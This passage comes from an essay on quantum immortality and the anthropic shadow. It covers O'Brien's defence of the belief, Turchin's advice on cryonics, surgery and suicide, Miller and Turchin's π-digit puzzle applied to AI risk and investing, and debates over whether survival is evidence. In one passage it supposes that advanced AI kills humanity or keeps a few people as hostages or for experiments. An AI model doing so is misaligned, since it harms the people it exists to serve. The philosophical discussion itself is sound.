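Mark William O'Brien gives a more systematic defence in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025), which the journal *Synthese* accepted. He directs it mainly at people such as Carroll and Wallace, who want a theory that contains the wave function and as little else as possible.

O'Brien assumes that only living successors count when a person assesses the value that comes from personal experience, so branches without a successor drop out of the calculation. If Bob instead gave those branches a value of zero, they would still pull the average down to 0.1(V + g). Leaving them out is a choice of values that comes before the Deutsch–Wallace theorem applies, so O'Brien thinks the proof "begins too late" to rule it out.

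O'Brien considers other arguments that the believer is irrational. A critic could judge agents by how often they achieve their goals, and believers would do badly, since most of their successors die. But this assumes that the goal is to survive in as many branches as possible, when the believer wants only to go on having experiences somewhere. The critic could instead add an axiom that rational people must care about every branch. O'Brien objects that the derivation of the Born rule does not need this axiom, and that it would add a fact about value to a theory that is appealing because it assumes so little.

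The critic could also adopt the philosopher David Lewis's account of personal identity, in which what looks like one person splitting is really two people who were exactly alike until they diverged. Bob would already be on a winning or a losing branch without knowing which, so he really could have a 90% chance of dying. The drawback is that this account requires a difference between the two Bobs that no observation before the draw could reveal. O'Brien concludes that critics who reject both the axiom and Lewis's account must accept that the dispute has no objective answer.

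A critic can concede much of this, because the measure objection does not need to show that every player is irrational. If nearly everyone cares about the branches in which they die, then nearly everyone has enough reason to refuse to play.

O'Brien's premise also does not settle whether to play. Knowing what kind of home one could give a child, to return to his comparison, does not settle whether to have one. That requires comparing futures with a child to futures without one. Similarly, Bob knows what he will experience if he wakes up, but he has to decide whether to give up waking in nine-tenths of his future.

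### What survivors would come to believe

If there is no objective answer, O'Brien suggests asking which attitude people could live with. He imagines a new kind of fusion reactor that supplies nearly all of humanity's energy. After the reactors have run for more than twenty years, physicists discover that the reactors should be setting off vacuum decay so often that everyone can expect to die within five minutes. No better theory turns up, and scientists eventually agree that many-worlds is true and that the reactors have been destroying humanity in almost every branch all along. If the weight of the surviving branches halved every five minutes, it would have halved about 2.1 million times in twenty years.

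In the story, people who reject quantum immortality are terrified at first, but they cannot stay terrified for decades in a world that looks safe. Closing the reactors at once would cause famine and war, and closing them slowly makes little sense if everyone is about to die. Many of the public doubt the science. Nothing happens, a new generation grows up with the idea, and those who still worry come to seem like fanatics. O'Brien acknowledges that belief in immortality wins for economic, social and psychological reasons, not because it has the better argument. He takes its success as evidence that the belief fits what humans care about, and adds that critics who changed their minds would violate Wallace's requirement of consistent preferences over time. But he concedes that it is unclear how the requirement applies when nearly all of a person's successors are dead.

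*Quantum immortality sounds exactly like the mythical hell*, another online post, answers arguments of this kind with the example of a pill that makes people ill but also makes them believe that taking it was a good idea. Everyone who has taken the pill approves, but that is no reason to take it. The decision belongs to someone who has not yet taken it, just as the decision to play the lottery belongs to someone who may not want to die.

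O'Brien's survivors are not drugged, and they have long experience of the situation. But they would remember twenty safe years whether or not the lost branches matter, so the memory cannot help them decide whether those branches do. *Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP* (2026), a partly humorous paper, gives an extreme example of this kind of selection. A computer guesses the answer to a hard problem at random, and everyone dies unless the guess is right. The survivors always see the first guess succeed, so they all conclude that any problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. They have not discovered a faster method. The procedure only shifts the burden "from runtime to body count", since for an n-bit answer everyone dies in the other 2ⁿ − 1 branches.

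O'Brien expects critics to object that the survivors are freak observers whose evidence misleads them. He answers that we may be in the worse position, since we have never lived through what they have, and that without an objective truth nobody is being misled. Critics may also attribute the survivors' attitude to normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will go on as usual. He replies that the survivors' habits reveal which attitude is livable. This is a fair answer if the question is only how survivors would feel, but it does not show why someone deciding whether to switch on the first reactor should adopt their feelings. Even in a single world, people who survive a dangerous habit for years often stop fearing it, which does not show that they were right to start.

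The survivors' behaviour is also doubtful evidence that they believe in immortality. In his preprint, Turchin describes Mary, who has survived several rounds of quantum suicide but still expects to die in the next few. She is thirsty but sees no point in fetching water, since she will be dead in 999 of 1,000 futures. After several more rounds she fetches it anyway. Turchin thinks she may become a believer against her will. But fetching water does not change her chance of survival, so it makes sense whether she weights by measure or renormalises. She will need the water if she lives and loses almost nothing by fetching it if she dies. Only her willingness to play another round would show that she had stopped counting her deaths. The people in O'Brien's story may likewise carry on with their lives without accepting his view. Public disbelief and the cost of closing the reactors are enough to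 explain why they leave them running.

### Turchin's practical conclusions

Turchin does not advise believers to take risks. He uses the broader term "multiverse immortality," which also covers survival through copies elsewhere in a very large universe. He gives it a probability of about one-half, which he admits is arbitrary. He ranks it as "Plan D" for avoiding death, after life extension, cryonics (preserving a body at low temperature in the hope of reviving it later) and reconstruction from digital records.

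Turchin thinks multiverse immortality makes cryonics more attractive. Suppose cryonics has a 0.1% chance of working, and the chance of living to 2100 without it is one in a million. Then cryonics has worked in nearly all the branches where he is alive in 2100. Turchin therefore raises his estimate of success to 50%, because that is how confident he is in multiverse immortality. Someone who weights branches by measure would leave the estimate at 0.1% and ask whether that chance is worth the price.

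The same disagreement is more serious in medicine. Turchin argues that a cancer patient who believes in multiverse immortality should prefer risky surgery that ends in either death or remission to a long course of chemotherapy, because the patient will only observe the remission. The measure objection is that if the surgery offers a lower chance of survival than chemotherapy, a patient who chooses it gives up more of the future and exposes their family to a greater risk of bereavement.

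Turchin firmly rejects suicide, however, because real methods of killing can fail, and discarding the branches in which the person dies gives those failures more weight. In the preprint, he considers a game with a weight of 0.9 on death, 0.09 on winning 1,000 dollars and 0.01 on an injury as bad as losing 100,000 dollars. Even if the player ignores death, the win contributes 90 and the injury −1,000, for a total of −910. The injured branches have only 1% of the original weight but 10% of the surviving weight. If the weight on winning were 0.0001, the injured branches would have 99% of the surviving weight.

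Turchin also discusses David Lewis's 2004 worry that a person who could not die should expect to live on in an increasingly damaged state. The philosopher István Aranyosi replied in 2012 that survival in the relevant sense requires consciousness, so one should expect to avoid the accident altogether rather than linger near death. Turchin finds this only partly reassuring, since many painful or disabling conditions leave a person fully conscious.

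In an idealised case such as vacuum decay, where nobody survives injured, this argument would not deter a believer. But it applies to any real attempt, whether or not the believer cares about lost measure. In Turchin's table of outcomes, suicide is "bad" if multiverse immortality is false and "very bad" if it is true, so no degree of belief in it could be a reason for suicide.

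## AI catastrophe and past near misses: what survival permits us to do and infer

The player of the gun and Bob both know the odds. With larger dangers, people are usually unsure of the odds, and they might learn something about them by surviving. The economist James Miller devised a thought experiment about this. *Quantum Immortality*, by Miller and Turchin, applies it to people who believe in quantum immortality but also think that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Turchin and Miller (2025) later published a version of the argument in a journal.

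### A digit of π and seven coins

A man guesses the tenth digit of π and goes to sleep. A machine then tosses seven coins whose results depend on quantum events. It kills him in his sleep unless his guess is right or all seven coins land heads. The guess has a 1/10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1/128 chance of all landing heads.

The digit is the same in every branch. If he guessed right, he survives in all of them, and if he guessed wrong, he survives only in branches with a weight of 1/128. His total chance of waking up, weighted by measure, is

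1/10 + 9/10 × 1/128 ≈ 10.7%

Of the 10.7% chance that he wakes, 10 percentage points come from a correct guess, so if he wakes he should be about 93.4% confident (10/10.7) that he guessed right. A commenter on the post notes that repeating the experiment would confirm this, since about 93.4% of the survivals would follow a correct guess.

A problem arises if he is certain that he will wake. Waking then tells him nothing new, so his confidence in his guess should not change. If it is 93.4% before he falls asleep, he can find out a digit of π by arranging to die if he is wrong, which Miller and Turchin call nonsensical. The alternative is that it stays at 10% after he wakes. Turchin reaches this answer by following the man's path. There is a 90% chance that he guessed wrong, but if he did, the coins are certain to save him, so he should expect that he survived because of the coins. This amounts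 to renormalising separately for each possible value of the digit.

A man who weights by measure does not have this problem. He is 10% confident before he sleeps, and he expects to die. His confidence rises to 93.4% only if he wakes, which is informative because he was not certain to wake.

The path-based answer is also a poor guide to betting. Suppose ten people each guess a different digit. The one who is right survives with a measure of 1 and the other nine with 1/128 each, so the correct guesser has 93.4% of the surviving measure. If all the survivors bet that the coins had saved them, the correct guesser would lose. A believer can reply that he wants to know about his own path, not about shares of a total. But he must then explain what makes a path his, beyond his present state and the weights of the branches.

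### An AI policy

In Miller and Turchin's analogy, the correct guess corresponds to the pessimists being wrong about AI. If alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, turns out to be easy, humanity survives in nearly every branch, whereas if it is hard, humanity survives only in a few lucky ones. With the same numbers, survivors should be 93.4% confident that alignment was easy, but this doesn't justify the same confidence now, before the danger has passed.

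To apply the measure objection, suppose simply that people survive in 10% of the weight of the future. A policy of slower, more careful development would double this to 20%, but would delay some benefits of AI and so reduce the value of each surviving life from 100 to 90. If death is worth zero, the value per person weighted by measure rises from

0.1 × 100 = 10 to 0.2 × 90 = 18

The renormalised value falls from 100 to 90. Someone who renormalises would reject the policy, and would still reject it if it raised the surviving weight to 100% with the same loss. Someone who weights by measure would accept the policy as long as a surviving life was worth more than 50.

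The policy also affects everyone else. A person who cares only about her own experiences might ignore the branches in which she dies, but this gives her no reason to ignore the deaths of others.

Quantum immortality does not imply that humanity will survive. In a comment on *embee's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Turchin distinguishes a future in which alignment is easy from one in which he is alone on an Earth full of hostile robots that keep failing to kill him. In October 2025 he suggested that an AI might also keep a few people alive as hostages or for experiments. Suppose that humanity survives in 0.01% of the weight, and that one particular person survives alone in a further 0.1%. Given that they survive, that person should expect to be alone with a probability of 0.1/0.11, or about 91%. So even a selfish believer in quantum immortality has a reason to want humanity's chances to improve,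 for much the same reason that the risk of injury counts against suicide.

### Investing for the worlds one survives

Miller and Turchin also apply the puzzle to investment. If the pessimists are right about AI, it will probably become very powerful soon, and anyone who survives by luck would do best to own shares in a company such as Microsoft. If they are wrong, AI may be less capable than they feared, in which case the shares would earn less. An investor therefore wants to know whether survival is more likely to come from luck or from the pessimists being wrong.

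A small investor choosing shares can sensibly consider only the worlds she survives, because her choice does not change her chance of survival and the money is no use to her if she is dead. As with the choice between prizes, dropping the branches in which she dies leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose AI shares are worth 100 to her if she survives by luck and 10 if AI was never dangerous, while another investment is worth 20 either way. With the probabilities from the π case, the shares have an expected value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.007 × 100 = 1.7, and the alternative about 2.1. Dividing both by the total chance of survival gives about 16 and 20, so the alternative is better on either calculation. The path-based answer reverses the ranking because it gives survival by luck a probability of 90%, which raises the expected value of the shares to 91.

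How much she should save is a separate question. If survival is unlikely, weighting by measure favours spending more now, because she can enjoy money spent today in every branch, including those where she dies later, but can enjoy her savings only in branches where she survives. An investment large enough to speed up dangerous research would change the chance of survival, so she could no longer ignore the branches where she dies.

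### Signs of a lucky future

Miller and Turchin suggest that a believer might already see signs of how she will survive, which they call the "future anthropic shadow". Their examples are a war over Taiwan, which could destroy important chip factories, and a chip shortage, either of which might slow AI development. The examples reflect the time of the post, in which they also note that the chipmaker Nvidia seemed likely to produce three million H100 processors in 2024.

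Suppose that branches with a war have 10% of the total weight, and that humanity survives in half of that weight but in only a tenth of the rest. Survivors after a war then have 5% of the total weight, and survivors without one have 9%. So 5/14, or about 36%, of the surviving weight has a war in its past. A forecaster today should still put the chance of war at 10%, because the catastrophe has not yet eliminated most of the branches without a war.

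One commenter compares belief in quantum immortality to hearing from a genie that one will live forever. A trader who trusted the genie should raise her estimate of the chance of war. But many-worlds implies only that some branch contains a survivor, whether or not there is a war, so that branch's existence is not evidence about which future she is heading for. Turchin concedes that it is unclear how the weight of future survivors could affect what one should expect to see now.

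### The anthropic shadow

The phrase "anthropic shadow" comes from a 2010 argument by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that survivors underestimate the risks they have come through, because nobody is left to observe the histories that ended in extinction. The argument does not depend on many-worlds. It is a reason for caution, since the danger may be greater than it appears from the historical record, whereas quantum immortality is supposed to make danger unimportant.

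Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, explains the argument using the example of a planet where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation. Suppose the chance of an eruption is 0.5 and each eruption has a 0.9 chance of ending all life. Each generation has a 0.5 chance of no eruption and a 0.05 chance of an eruption that life survives. Where life has survived, the expected frequency of past eruptions is 0.05/0.55 = 1/11. Anyone who took this as the true chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, a figure that appears in the 2010 paper.

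Thomas objects that this calculation ignores what the inhabitants can infer from having survived. Suppose they look back over eleven generations and find a single eruption, which was not fatal. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption is 1/2 or 1/11.

| Evidence | Odds |
|---|---|
| One eruption in eleven generations, given that life survived | 3.9 to 1 in favour of 1/2 |
| Life survived all eleven generations | 281 to 1 in favour of 1/11 |
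| Both together | 72 to 1 in favour of 1/11 |

The first row shows the effect that worried Ćirković and his colleagues. The effect in the second row is much stronger, because life would have only about a 0.14% chance of lasting eleven generations if the chance of an eruption were 1/2, compared with 39% if it were 1/11. The combined odds are the same as for a coin that lands heads once in eleven tosses. Once the inhabitants know how many eruptions there were, the chance that none was fatal depends only on how deadly eruptions are, so their survival is no further evidence about how often eruptions happen.

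Thomas then imagines Jill, a Martian whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. She reads the same geological record as Jack, an Earthling, and can use it as ordinary evidence of how often eruptions occur. Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, but he has the same evidence as Jill, apart from knowing that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why his being Jack should make frequent eruptions more or less likely.

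Similar reasoning applies to the Cold War. Suppose its chance of causing extinction was either 90% or 10%, and both hypotheses were equally plausible beforehand. Survival is nine times as likely if the risk was 10%. Imagine someone in 1945 who must choose the forecast that any survivors will make and wants it to be accurate. The forecast matters only in histories with survivors, and the risk was 10% in nine out of ten of those. She should therefore tell the survivors to be 90% confident in the lower figure, rather than 50%.

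Two well-known rules for reasoning about one's place among observers support this answer. Under the self-sampling assumption, one reasons as if drawn at random from all the observers who exist. The self-indication assumption adds that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. The rules often give different answers, but here both give nine to one if the histories in which humanity survived all have the same population.

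So the shadow gives no reason to multiply the number of past near misses by some factor. The record may still be a poor guide for other reasons, for instance because it is short or the risk has changed. If nobody knows how deadly a near miss could have been, surviving several is also evidence that each was less dangerous than people feared.

### The best reply on behalf of the shadow

Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) makes the same criticism using an imagined catastrophe that turns the sky permanently green instead of killing anyone. People who still see a blue sky will have had fewer catastrophes than average, but they have no reason to adjust their estimate. The statistician Jonas Moss objected that we can never observe the equivalent of a green sky, so we should calculate everything on the assumption that we survived. Moss later withdrew the argument.

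Crisford also looks for assumptions under which the anthropic shadow would hold. Suppose there are so many inhabited planets that life is sure to last until our stage of history on some of them, however frequent catastrophes are. If I treat myself as a random draw only from observers who live at that stage, my planet's survival is no surprise. The second row of the table then disappears, and the inhabitants should favour the higher chance of eruption by 3.9 to 1.

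This position is consistent, but it depends on leaving out everyone who lived at an earlier or later stage. Including them makes survival count as evidence again. It is also hard to say what the same stage would be for an alien species. Crisford concludes that the shadow is no more reliable than other arguments whose results depend on which observers one counts. Thomas's argument also relies on a disputed assumption, that ordinary reasoning about chances still holds when the outcome affects how many people will exist.

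Crisford imagines two guns to test the claim that survival is uninformative. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random and survives a round. If she has learned nothing, she should not mind switching guns for the second round. But a player who always switches has about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one-half for a player who keeps the same gun.

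A believer in quantum immortality could reply that some version of her survives either way. She agrees with defenders of the shadow that she can't learn from surviving which gun she has. But she doesn't share their worry that the danger is greater than it looks, because she doesn't mind how great it is.

### Does surviving the gun support many-worlds?

Tegmark's player is 99.9% confident in many-worlds after surviving ten rounds because she treats survival as certain under many-worlds but very unlikely under collapse. If she should instead use 1/1,024 for both, because that is also the weight of the branch where she lives in many-worlds, her survival is not evidence for either theory.

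Mallah argues that survival is no evidence for or against many-worlds. Imagine that 200 people in a population of 10 billion play one round. In a single world about 100 of them survive, and in many-worlds exactly half of their measure survives. The probability of finding oneself to be a surviving player is about 100 in 10 billion in either case. Mallah allows an exception if the player is the only observer who ever existed. A long run of survival would then support many-worlds, because in a single world there would probably be nobody left to observe anything.

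In a 2004 paper, Papineau also denied that survival supports many-worlds. Many-worlds guarantees that there will be a survivor, but the player learns more specifically that she is the survivor. Papineau thought this was no more likely in many-worlds than in a single world, just as seeing "up" in an ordinary spin measurement does not confirm many-worlds.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* compares this with a dispute about fine-tuning, the apparent fact that slightly different physical constants would have made life impossible. Some philosophers explain fine-tuning by proposing many universes with different constants, of which we could only observe one that permits life. Roger White objects that this explains why some universe permits life, but not why ours does. O'Brien argues that White's objection and Papineau's either both succeed or both fail, although Papineau, Carroll and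 Wallace all regard such explanations of fine-tuning as viable.

One could answer that the player existed before the game, so she can ask how likely she in particular was to survive, whereas nobody existed before the constants were set. O'Brien replies that this assumes a fact, beyond physical and psychological continuity, about which future person is her. Without such a fact, "I am the survivor" is a tautology, because after an instant death there is nobody else she could be. In a spin measurement, by contrast, she could have found herself seeing "down".

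Mallah accepts the argument from fine-tuning but rejects the one from the gun, because other people would be alive to observe the world even if every player died. This difference matters only if the player should reason as a random member of the whole population. She already knew that she was playing, so she may think the relevant comparison is among players, or among her own possible futures. The disagreement is then about whether she should renormalise when weighing evidence.

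The measure objection does not settle this question, because it concerns what she should care about when she chooses. She can still refuse an eleventh round, whichever answer is right.
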